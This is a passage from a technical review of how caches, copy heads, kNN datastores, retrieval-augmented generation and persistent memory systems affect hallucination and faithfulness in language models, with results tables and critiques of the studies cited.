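Interest in both methods faded when transformers arrived, because attention can already look up any earlier token. In *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022) found that a cache still helps a transformer, especially if the model also trains with it. Their method, TRIME, uses the combined formula during training, so training can adjust both the current hidden state and the stored ones to make comparing them more useful. TRIME can also use text from outside the current document.

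In a model with 247 million parameters that processed 3,072 tokens at a time, adding a cache after training lowered perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger Wikipedia collection, from 18.70 to 18.26. Training with the cache lowered it to 17.76 without slowing the model down. In a smaller model that processed 150 tokens at a time, TRIME's cache of the current segment lowered perplexity only slightly, from 25.87 to 25.60.

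The improvement came from rarer words. Perplexity fell from 240 to 198 for words that occurred at most ten times in the evaluation text, but rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.47, for the most common words. This is encouraging for faithfulness, since rare words include many of the names that summaries get wrong. But Zhong and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, only how well their models predicted text and translated.

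### A cache that retrieves the wrong words

Wan and colleagues suspected that the cache contributed little even after training with TRIME. They tested this with sentence templates like the jester example. The two correct next words always occur in the prompt, so a good cache should find them without the output layer. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the two correct words were the top two predictions.

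| Model | Training | Output layer and cache | Cache alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Ordinary | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | TRIME | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | HistAlign | 63.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Ordinary | 75.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRIME | 77.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | HistAlign | 82.2 | 82.2 |

TRIME's cache almost never ranked both correct words first. In the jester example, it ranked irrelevant words such as "to" and "jester" highly. Wan and colleagues call this misalignment, meaning that the stored states closest to the current hidden state aren't the most useful ones. In another example, someone names Houston and Pennsylvania as favourites and is about to say which they especially love. TRIME's cache ranked "I" and "and" above "Houston". The full model's top three words were "Pennsylvania", "Philadelphia" and "Pittsburgh", although the text doesn't mention Philadelphia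 or Pittsburgh.

TRIME's training objective can explain the weak cache. Suppose the output layer contributes $a$ to the correct token's exponentiated score, the cache contributes $b$, and the token's final probability is $P$. Training then pushes the cache's score up with a force of

$$(1-P)\,\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $P$ is 0.6 and the output layer contributes 99% of the total, the force on the cache is 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004, compared with 0.396 on the output layer. A cache that starts weak therefore learns slowly, and once the output layer predicts the token well, the cache hardly learns at all.

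### How HistAlign trains the cache

HistAlign, the method that Wan and colleagues propose, trains the cache directly. For each token in the training text, it looks for earlier places where the same token came next. These are the positive examples, and all other earlier places are negative ones. It then ranks all the stored tokens by how similar their output embeddings are to the correct token's. If "housing" is correct, for instance, "accommodations" should rank above "children". The extra loss is

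$$\sum_t \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}_t} \sum_{\substack{j > i \\ j \notin \mathcal{P}_t}} \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(h_t,h_j) - \mathrm{sim}(h_t,h_i) + (j-i)\,m\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of positive examples, $i$ and $j$ are positions in the ranking, and sim is the dot product of two hidden states divided by the square root of their dimension. The margin $m$, usually 0.001, sets how far below a positive example each negative one should score.

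Suppose the current state has a similarity of 2.0 to the state stored before "housing", 1.5 to the one before "accommodations" and 2.3 to the one before "children". "Accommodations" adds nothing to the loss because its similarity is already far enough below that of "housing". "Children", two places below "housing" in the ranking, adds 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.002 = 0.302. Training will therefore move the current state closer to the one stored before "housing" and further from the one stored before "children".

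The ranking is meant to help the cache suggest a sensible alternative when the correct word hasn't occurred before. But the formula compares negative examples only with positive ones, so it gives no training signal in those cases. Any benefit must come from training on words that did recur. Wan and colleagues don't report a comparison with an unranked loss, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributes.

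HistAlign adds this loss to the ordinary one, then uses the cache when it generates text. Wan and colleagues describe the extra computation as small. Training took about as long as before for summarization, but for stories, training GPT-2 Large took 11.5 hours instead of 6.

### Effects on stories

To test coherence, Wan and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of a story and had it write up to 256 more. The coherence score is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the continuation, multiplied by 100.

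| Model | Training | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Ordinary | 53.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | TRIME | 57.6 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | HistAlign | 61.3 | 90.1 | 87.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Ordinary | 52.4 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRIME | 53.1 | 90.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | HistAlign | 53.5 | 89.4 | 86.8 |

HistAlign raised the coherence score by 7.5 points in the small model but by only 1.1 in the large one. The score is questionable because, with ordinary training, the large model scored below the small one despite being the stronger language model. A cache could also raise the score just by repeating words from the prompt.

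Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because diversity didn't fall and human raters preferred HistAlign's continuations to TRIME's for fluency (46% to 17%) as well as coherence. But the raters didn't compare HistAlign with a model trained the ordinary way. The texts were also short, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cache prevents contradictions late in a long story.

### Effects on summaries and descriptions of tables

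For summaries, Wan and colleagues used BART-Large, an encoder-decoder model. Its cache stored the encoder's hidden states for the article instead of the model's own output, so the model could use the cache to copy only from the article. The table gives scores for ordinary training, TRIME and HistAlign, in that order. DAE is an error rate here, so lower is better.

| Measure | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
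|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 22.2 → 22.9 → 23.1 | 72.6 → 72.7 → 74.9 |
| DAE error rate | 68.0 → 66.3 → 63.2 | 7.0 → 7.1 → 5.7 |
| Entity precision | 72.7 → 74.3 → 75.7 | 93.5 → 93.4 → 93.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.4 → 36.5 → 35.5 | 30.6 → 30.6 → 30.0 |

HistAlign improved all three faithfulness measures on both datasets. On 100 XSum summaries, human raters judged 19.3% faithful with ordinary training, 20.0% with TRIME and 26.3% with HistAlign. HistAlign's improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant, but nearly three quarters of its summaries were still judged unfaithful.

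Wan and colleagues attribute the lower ROUGE scores to hallucinations in the reference summaries. This explanation is convincing for XSum but less so for CNN/DailyMail, where references stay closer to the articles and nobody rated the summaries by hand.

The study also doesn't compare HistAlign with a baseline that copies equally often, as Ladhak and colleagues recommend. A cache encourages copying by design, so HistAlign may have improved faithfulness mainly by making summaries more extractive. That could still be useful, but a simpler method might achieve the same improvement.

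The sample outputs show both the value and the limits of copying. In one article, an International Monetary Fund official says the world economy is at a "delicate juncture". BART changed the quotation to "critical juncture" with ordinary training and to "dangerous situation" with TRIME, while the HistAlign version had the right words.

Another article reports that the boxer Derry Mathews beat the Canadian Tony Luis after two other opponents had withdrawn, one because of illness and one because he couldn't get a visa. HistAlign's summary gave illness as the reason for both withdrawals. It also said that "the Canadian" had won the judges' decision, when he had lost. The version with ordinary training described the withdrawals correctly. These are intrinsic errors, which entity precision wouldn't detect.

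In the third task, BART-Large wrote sentences about tables from the LogicNLG dataset. The changes from ordinary training were small. Three of four automatic faithfulness scores rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and one fell by 0.3. Many of the sentences require comparing numbers, for example to find which cricketer played the most matches, and a model can't do that by copying alone.

### Is the softmax bottleneck the reason?

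Wan and colleagues argue that a cache helps because it overcomes the softmax bottleneck. They say the cache's scores add to the output layer's scores, which in effect gives each word a different embedding in each context. But their formula actually adds the exponentials of the scores. Suppose a word has a score of 1 from the output layer and −3 from the cache. Adding the scores gives −2, whose exponential is 0.14. Adding the exponentials gives 2.72 + 0.05, or 2.77. The cache therefore can't directly make a word less likely, however low its score. "Queen" becomes less probable only because other words take a larger share.

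Their conclusion about rank still holds after this correction, because a sum of exponentials is not subject to the bound, for the same reason that a mixture of softmaxes is not. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 dimensions, the measured rank on the templates rose from 762 to 836 with TRIME and to 854 with HistAlign.

However, rank doesn't explain why HistAlign works better than TRIME. In GPT-2 Large, both methods had a rank of 1,377, but the cache alone found the two correct words in 82.2% of prompts with HistAlign and 0.1% with TRIME. The more likely reason is that HistAlign taught the cache which words to retrieve.

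The same test on LLaMA2-7B, a much larger model, supports this explanation but casts doubt on how much large models need a cache. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B solved every template without a cache, so it didn't need one for this task. TRIME's cache alone still never ranked the correct words among its top ten, as one would expect if the cache has little to learn once the output layer succeeds. HistAlign's cache alone was right every time.

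Wan and colleagues note that LLaMA2's rank still can't exceed its 4,096 dimensions. But they measured a rank of only 3,332, so the test doesn't show that this limit hurt the model's performance. They didn't test the model on stories or summaries, where a repaired cache might have been more useful.

### Pointer-like output layers

Chang and colleagues modified the output layer to use a separate vector to score the words that occur in the context. Their method adds scores before taking exponentials, so it can make a word in the context less likely as well as more likely. A cache that adds exponentials can't learn to exclude words in this way. After the words "I like tennis, baseball, golf, basketball, and", GPT-2's most probable next word was "tennis" again. With the modified layer, the top three were "football", "volleyball" and "soccer".

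The effect on summary faithfulness depended on the model. The table gives FactCC scores, multiplied by 100, for the standard output layer and a version combining several of the modifications.

| Model | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 25.4 → 27.3 | 46.2 → 48.1 |
| T5-Base | 24.9 → 26.0 | 47.8 → 48.7 |
| BART-Base | 24.1 → 24.2 | 47.9 → 48.3 |
| BART-Large | 26.3 → 24.8 | 49.5 → 50.0 |

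The gains were smaller in the larger models, and on XSum the largest model got worse. Three older pointer methods also lowered BART-Large's score on XSum, to between 25.5 and 25.8. Wan and colleagues' caches, however, raised the same model's FactCC score on XSum by about a point. Differences this small may not mean much. For ordinary BART-Large on CNN/DailyMail, the two papers report FactCC scores of 49.5 and 72.6, so the score depends on details of the setup.

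Chang and colleagues also had GPT-2 Small continue Wikipedia articles. With the modified layer, the model's proper nouns overlapped 21% more with those in the prompt but only 9% more with those in the real continuation. Some of the extra copying was therefore probably misplaced, although a name can be appropriate without appearing in the real continuation. They did no human evaluation, so we don't know whether readers would have found the texts more coherent or the summaries more faithful.

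### Learning to copy from the start

Wan and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both modified models that had already finished pretraining. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), Godey and Artzi instead include a copying mechanism throughout pretraining. They had earlier argued that the output layer weakens the training signal. In the new paper, they estimate that about 60% of the tokens in a typical training collection have already occurred in the preceding 4,000 tokens, so a model has many opportunities to copy.

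Their mechanism is a form of pointer network. A second output layer, the copy head, uses attention to choose earlier positions and predicts the tokens found there. The ordinary output layer decides whether to use the copy head by giving a probability $a_t$ to a special copy token, which never appears in the text. The copy head can decline by attending to a dummy position called the sink, with probability $s_t$. The final prediction is

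$$P(w \mid c_t) = (1-g_t)\,P_{\text{LM}}(w \mid c_t) + g_t\,P_{\text{copy}}(w \mid c_t), \qquad g_t = a_t(1-s_t)$$

Suppose an article has mentioned Sadiq Khan, and the model has just written "Sadiq" again. If $a_t$ is 0.4 and $s_t$ is 0.5, the copy head's weight is their product, 0.2. If the ordinary layer gives "Khan" a probability of 0.3 and the copy head gives it 0.9, its final probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.42. The model learns when to copy by training on the ordinary prediction loss, without the extra loss that HistAlign needs.

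Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the largest on 200 billion tokens. The models used full attention to the whole context, sliding-window attention, or a hybrid of the two. In sliding-window attention, each layer attends only to a limited number of recent tokens (256 in the largest models). At the largest size, sliding-window models with the copy head needed half as much training to reach the final loss of the same design without it. Full-attention and hybrid models needed four fifths as much. The copy head slowed training at that size by about 3%.

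Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks rose by less than a point. The biggest gains, of 2.5 to 4 points, were on LAMBADA, where copying often gives the answer. Predictions also improved, on average, for tokens where the model gave the copy token almost no probability. By contrast, Grave and colleagues' neural cache, which used a fixed weight, made predictions worse where copying was inappropriate.

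Godey and Artzi measured copying more directly by giving the 1.7-billion-parameter models a series of random tokens followed by an exact repetition, so the models could predict the second half only by copying. When the whole sequence was 2,048 tokens long, the standard full-attention model did worse on the second half than assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would have. The version with a copy head predicted it almost perfectly. Random tokens are unlike ordinary text, but the result contradicts the assumption that attention makes a separate copying mechanism redundant.

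### Why a cache added afterwards no longer helps

Godey and Artzi also added a neural cache to their finished standard models and tuned its settings. The table gives perplexity on web text for the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

| Attention | Standard | With neural cache | With copy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Hybrid | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| Sliding window | 9.65 | 9.63 | 9.24 |

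The best setting gave the cache at most 0.2% of the weight, which almost switched it off. The same method had lowered a recurrent network's perplexity by 30% in 2016 and a transformer's by about 2% in 2022. Adding a cache therefore seems to improve a reasonably well-trained transformer very little if the model wasn't trained with one.

Training with a copy head mattered much more than the head's exact design. In models with 135 million parameters and full attention, several ways of combining a pointer with the output layer gave perplexities between 15.85 and 15.94, compared with 16.34 for the standard model. The best method adapted from Chang and colleagues reached 16.19.

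According to Godey and Artzi, the copy head works mainly by giving the rest of the network a better training signal. To test this, they let the copy head read the hidden states but stopped its training signal from reaching the layers that produce them. Perplexity was then 16.22, and only about a quarter of the improvement remained. The model also copied much less, as the average probability of the copy token fell from 21% to 5%. The experiment shows that the earlier layers have to adapt to the copy head, but it doesn't show why. A cache or pointer could need suitable hidden states even if the output layer caused no bottleneck.

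A second test removed the bottleneck by training models to predict single bytes instead of tokens. This left only 257 possible outputs, fewer than the 576 dimensions of the hidden state. The copy head no longer improved predictions, although the model still used it about as much. This supports the bottleneck explanation more directly, but switching to bytes also had other effects. A context of 2,048 bytes holds only about 500 tokens of text, so it offers fewer names and phrases to copy, and copying a byte saves less work than copying a whole word.

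### Finding information in long documents

The copy head can reach every earlier token, so it should help most when the model's attention can't. Godey and Artzi tested this by hiding a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler text. Averaged over all lengths and positions, the copy head raised the success rate from 14.3% to 99.4% for the sliding-window model, from 58.2% to 83.6% for the hybrid, and from 49.7% to 54.8% for the full-attention model. With or without the copy head, the full-attention model failed completely once the text reached 16,000 tokens, four times the length of its training texts.

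The question makes the number easier to find by repeating the words "special magic number" from the hidden sentence. The copy head helped the sliding-window model much less on BABILong, which asks questions about facts scattered through a long text. Average accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 16.1%. Being able to copy from anywhere in a document evidently doesn't enable a model to reason about what it finds.

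Another experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Godey and Artzi added 5 to 50 irrelevant paragraphs when fine-tuning the models and 5 to 500 when testing them. In one version, the model processed each paragraph separately, and only the copy head could use the paragraphs when the model answered. With five irrelevant paragraphs, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had with normal access. With 500, they gave the exact answer to 34% to 38% of the questions. Standard models that could access the paragraphs only through their last attention layer scored 14%, the same as a model that had no access to them.

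This is good evidence that the answers came from the documents, since the copy head was the only route to them. But the documents supported the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if a document contradicted its stored knowledge. It also scored only the final answers, which are usually short and easy to copy.

Results on longer output were mixed. After fine-tuning on instructions, the models summarized government reports, meetings and sets of news articles from LongBench, a benchmark that scores summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. The table shows scores without and with the copy head.

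| Attention | Government reports | Meetings | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22.2 → 24.7 | 20.5 → 19.8 | 19.0 → 22.5 |
| Hybrid | 22.1 → 24.8 | 20.2 → 19.0 | 14.8 → 18.0 |
| Sliding window | 13.7 → 18.6 | 19.3 → 20.5 | 12.4 → 14.7 |

Before this fine-tuning, the full-attention model averaged 10.2 on the three tasks with the copy head and 11.8 without it. The fine-tuned full-attention model also scored lower with the copy head on LongBench's version of HotpotQA, at 23.7 compared with 27.1.

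*Copy-Paste Language Models* doesn't measure hallucination or faithfulness in any of its experiments, including those in its appendices. Overlap with a reference is a poor substitute, as HistAlign's results on XSum showed. Testing the copy head on passages with altered facts, like those of Longpre and colleagues, would show whether it makes a model more likely to follow its source when the source contradicts what the model learned in training.

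## Do external and long-term memories reduce hallucination?

A cache or copy head can only repeat tokens that already occur in the current text. An external memory stores information outside that text, such as an encyclopedia or a record of past conversations, so it can supply facts that the model never learned. Whether this reduces hallucination depends on what the memory gives the model. A memory that suggests single words has lowered perplexity without improving the generated text. Putting whole documents in the prompt has made answers much more factual, although models still make claims that those documents don't support. Systems that write their own memories often store false or outdated notes, which can make later answers wrong.

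### A datastore of next words

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the k-nearest-neighbours language model (kNN-LM) in *Generalization through Memorization*. It works like the neural cache and also needs no further training, but it searches much more text. A trained model first reads a collection of documents, which may be its own training data, and stores each hidden state $k_i$ with the next token $v_i$ in a datastore.

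When the model writes, the system finds the stored hidden states nearest to the current one, $h_t$, and turns their distances into probabilities:

$$P_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid c_t) \propto \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_t,\; v_i = w} \exp\big(-d(k_i, h_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of nearest neighbours, often more than a thousand, and $d$ is the distance between two hidden states. The final prediction is a weighted average, or interpolation, of the datastore's prediction and the model's own:

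$$P(w \mid c_t) = \lambda\, P_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid c_t) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{LM}}(w \mid c_t)$$

$\lambda$ is the same for every token, unlike the copy head's weight. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the method works because recognizing similar contexts may be easier than predicting the next word.

### Lower perplexity without better text

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether the lower perplexity leads to better writing. They gave two models the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had them write 150 more. The models were GPT-2 Small with a datastore of 117 million entries and a TRIME model trained with its memory. The table compares each model with and without its external datastore.

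| Measure | GPT-2 Small with kNN-LM | TRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 14.8 → 12.6 | 17.0 → 15.5 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.773 → 0.793 | 0.889 → 0.885 |
| Perplexity of the output according to GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 → 14.8 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Relevance to the prompt (higher is better) | 11.7 → 11.7 | 13.0 → 12.3 |
| Overlap with the names in the real continuation (higher is better) | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.08 |

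The datastore made both models better at predicting human text but did not consistently improve the text they generated. The overlap in names, which is a weak test for invented people and places, gives no sign that the datastore reduced hallucination.

Three English teachers and editors then each compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred plain GPT-2 in 51% of cases and the kNN-LM in 49%. They found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. With so few judgments, the test could have missed a modest difference. Both systems made serious errors. In one GPT-2 text, a person born in 1584 was still alive in 1742, and in one kNN-LM text, a northbound highway curved both northeast and northwest.

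TRIME without its external datastore could still copy from the current text. The comparison therefore tests only the external memory and isn't evidence against local caches.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the kNN-LM raised the probability of only 42% of the tokens in the human text and lowered that of the other 58%. Perplexity can still improve, because the datastore can raise a token's probability by a much larger factor than it can lower it. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value in the GPT-2 test, a datastore that gives the correct token no probability leaves it with 75% of its original probability, which adds 0.29 to the loss. A datastore that gives the correct token a probability of 1 can raise its overall probability from 0.01 to 0.26, which lowers the loss by 3.2, enough to offset 11 tokens to which the datastore gave no probability.

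Generated text doesn't have this protection. Drawing a token from the weighted average is equivalent to drawing it from the datastore's prediction a quarter of the time, so the datastore's poor suggestions can enter the text. Nucleus sampling, which the main test used, removes only the least likely of these.

The second explanation is that retrieval gets worse as the model writes. The datastore contains human text, but the search uses hidden states computed from the model's own output, which is a form of exposure bias. As the output grew longer, uncertainty rose faster in the datastore's predictions than in the model's own, and the two sets of predictions differed more. These measurements fit the explanation but don't show that worse retrieval lowered the quality of the text. The researchers also used a fixed $\lambda$ chosen for low perplexity, so a version that used the datastore only when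 its prediction was confident might have done better.

### Similar wording, wrong answer

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three larger models, including Llama 3 8B. A datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews lowered perplexity on Wikipedia for all three. It also tended to help with simple classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Accuracy usually fell on questions that require knowledge or reasoning, though mostly by less than a point.

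The method can introduce factual errors. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model correctly answered Tesco without the datastore. The datastore contained a news story in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", and because that phrase resembles the question, the kNN-LM answered Asda.

Geng and colleagues then built datastores so that the retrieved neighbours always included the correct answer. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 24% to 46% on Natural Questions and from 25% to 50% on HotpotQA. Better retrieval would therefore help a lot, but the model still missed at least half of the questions. A kNN-LM uses the surrounding text only to find a match. The model never processes the passage that follows "Supermarket giant", so it can't detect that the story contains no claim about which chain is largest.

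### Putting documents in the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents related to the question and adds them to the context, so the model has access to all of them when it writes its answer.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, provided early evidence that external memory can reduce hallucination. They trained versions of BART-Large to discuss topics such as sport and music, with or without documents from Wikipedia. Researchers from their laboratory rated 100 replies from each version on topics that hadn't appeared in training.

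| System | Documents | Replies with false content | Replies with some correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

RAG-Sequence writes a reply from each document separately and then combines the results. RAG-Token can draw on a different document for every token, which Shuster and colleagues suspect leads it to mix up facts. But FiD-RAG also combines documents as it writes, and with five documents it hallucinated least. The effect of the number of documents is clearer, since both systems tested with five and 25 documents produced more false content with 25.

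The raters judged whether replies were true, so these are gains in factuality, which differs from faithfulness to a source. For example, FiD-RAG wrote that Thierry Henry managed the football club Monaco. This was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but had since become false, so the reply was faithful to an outdated source. Plain BART had written that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, although he is French and was born in 1977.

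### Retrieval can discourage abstention

Retrieved documents don't always contain the answer, and adding them can make a model less likely to decline to answer. In tests for *Sufficient Context* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34% to 31%.

The models refused less often and performed better overall, but when the documents lacked the necessary information, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. On HotpotQA, they also answered at least 35% of such questions correctly, partly from knowledge stored in their parameters, and these answers were factual but not faithful to the documents.

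A system that declined whenever its documents were insufficient would lose these correct answers. *Sufficient Context* instead combines a judgment of whether the documents are sufficient with the model's confidence. On HotpotQA, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B's most reliable answers by more than 10% over using confidence alone. It didn't help Gemma on Musique, a harder set where the model rarely answered correctly.

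### Real sources, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues found in three-turn conversations that models with web search often cite real sources that don't support their claims. Search reduced each kind of fault on research questions, and the table shows the percentage of claims affected without and with search.

| Model | Wrong or nonexistent source | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
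| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 83.9 → 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 51.6 |

Search removed most false references from both models' answers, but it did much less to correct GPT-5.2's claims about what the sources contain. One reason is that the models couldn't directly open PDF files, the main format for many research papers. GPT-5.2 cited papers more often, while Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages. Some unsupported claims were therefore about text that never entered the context, so they aren't evidence that the model ignored what it had read.

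Commercial products have the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly as they work, cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, despite their sellers' claims.

High faithfulness scores for retrieval systems can also mislead. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several search methods, all of which scored between 0.89 and 0.90 for faithfulness. A version with no documents scored 0.98, because the metric subtracts points only for claims that contradict the context, and an empty context contradicts nothing. The scores show that contradictions were rare, but not whether the documents supported the answers. The paper credits a prompt that told the model to use only the retrieved passages, but all the search methods shared that prompt, so comparing them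 can't show how much it helped.

### Does the model use the passage it cites?

A model may write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to support it, so a citation can be correct without showing where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

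Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

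Citations moved to the altered passage in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a set based on web pages. In another version of the test, 79% to 90% of the altered passages received a citation, but the model had already cited all of them before the change, so these higher rates do not show that the change attracted citations.

The result shows that copied wording can determine a citation, but the 13% figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. With the added words, the plot summary slightly supports the answer, so some of the moved citations are more reasonable than they look. The test could also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answered from memory and then found a suitable passage might keep its citation.

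Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two did about as well as the original and one slightly worse. The experiment could have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement in citations from this training. The agents couldn't run their own searches in the test, so every model had the same evidence.

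### Memories that persist across sessions

A memory system lets a chatbot or agent use information from past conversations. A language model extracts facts from each conversation and stores them as short notes, which later conversations may update. When the user asks a question, the system searches for relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. This is a form of retrieval, but a model wrote the notes, so they may contain hallucinations.

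*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for locating errors in memory systems. It contains long conversations with 20 invented users, about 15,000 facts that a system should remember, and 3,467 questions. In one example of an extraction error, an assistant wrongly refers to a user's friend as Mark. The user mentions Joseph in reply, but the system stores "Mark". In an update error, the memory might still describe a user's health as "good" after it has worsened to "poor".

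The table gives percentages for five systems. The first column is the share of facts each system stored, and the second is the accuracy of everything it stored.

| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of notes | Correct updates | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74 | 60 | 62 | 67 | 15 | 18 |
| Zep | – | – | 47 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 61 | 16 | 54 | 22 | 24 |
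| Mem0 | 43 | 61 | 26 | 53 | 19 | 28 |
| Memobase | 15 | 32 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 35 |

No system's notes were more than about 61% accurate. Fewer than 2% of updates were hallucinated, but only because most systems missed the majority of updates and couldn't wrongly revise facts they had never stored.

Omissions can also hide a rise in hallucination. A longer version of the benchmark added irrelevant material to extend each user's conversations to about a million tokens. Mem0 then stored only 3% of the facts, yet its hallucinated answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17% of all questions, because it left more questions unanswered. Among the questions it did answer, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 27% to 38%.

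The systems that stored the most facts generally answered best, and Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction and updating carry through to the answers. But the systems differ in many other ways. The main comparison also leaves out the simpler alternative of a model that reads the whole conversation, so it can't show whether memory systems hallucinate less than that. Several of the researchers helped develop MemOS, which performed best.

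### Cleaner notes, similar answers

If bad notes cause most of the wrong answers, better notes should reduce them. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to improve the notes by keeping facts, events and instructions in separate stores. In the paper's example, one note records that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, and another records that a friend took it and their headache improved. A search for "headache" may retrieve the note about the friend and miss the warning. MemGuard searches the stores that suit the question and follows recorded links between notes.

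On HaluMem, MemGuard stored 90% of the facts, and its notes were 90% accurate. Its answers improved much less. It hallucinated on 16.3% of questions and answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 15.2% and 67.2% for MemOS.

MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini and the earlier systems used GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference in answers. The judge differed too, so the gain in accuracy is also uncertain. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, its notes were 75% accurate. This was still better than the best earlier system, but by less than half the original margin.

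MemGuard also retrieved about 90% of the facts needed for the questions, so many of its wrong answers must have come after the right notes had reached the prompt. Better storage can't fix those errors. On another benchmark, retrieving more notes raised average accuracy but made the model more likely to answer questions that the conversation couldn't settle. Retrieved documents had a similar effect in *Sufficient Context*.

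### Learned memory vectors

Other systems store earlier context as vectors instead of text. *MemoryPrompt* (Rakotonirina and Baroni, 2024) splits a long text into segments and adds a small recurrent network to a frozen language model. After each segment, the network turns the last hidden state into five vectors and places them before the next segment. During training, the network learns what to carry forward.

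They tested whether the model could track facts that change. In one text, Stephen V is a shah and later a governor, and the model has to give his current office. On texts of 150 to 190 statements in which only one fact could change, the 125-million-parameter OPT model was right 92% of the time with the memory and 35% of the time with the whole text in its context. None of the larger OPT models exceeded 43%. The comparison favours the memory, because the models that read the whole text had seen a few examples of the task but hadn't trained on it.

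When 25 to 50 other facts could also change, accuracy with the memory fell to 26%, below the 31% expected from picking at random among the answers in the text. A 2.7-billion-parameter model that read the whole text scored 41%. Rakotonirina and Baroni suspect that five vectors can't hold so many facts. A learned memory of this kind can keep a few facts up to date, but it's a poor substitute for a detailed record.

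### When a memory is worse than none

What a summary leaves out can determine whether a later correction works. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with problems such as finding the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The correct total is $46. Kwon led the model to accept that the pens cost $27 in total, which gives an answer of $55, and then compressed the conversation into a short note. A correction given in a new session identified the mistake but not the right answer.

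If the note contained only the wrong total, no model could recalculate it. Four of the eight models confidently repeated $55, but declined to answer when the memory was empty. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases. When the interface forced them to enter a number, these models gave the wrong value from memory 72% to 100% of the time. They never gave that value with an empty memory, though they could still have entered another wrong number.

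A model that repeats $55 is faithful to its memory but factually wrong, so making it depend more on its context wouldn't help. The stored conclusion was always false, so the finding doesn't show that lossy memories in general are worse than empty ones. A note with only the correct total would have been useful. Kwon also doesn't estimate how often real memory systems lose the information needed for a correction.

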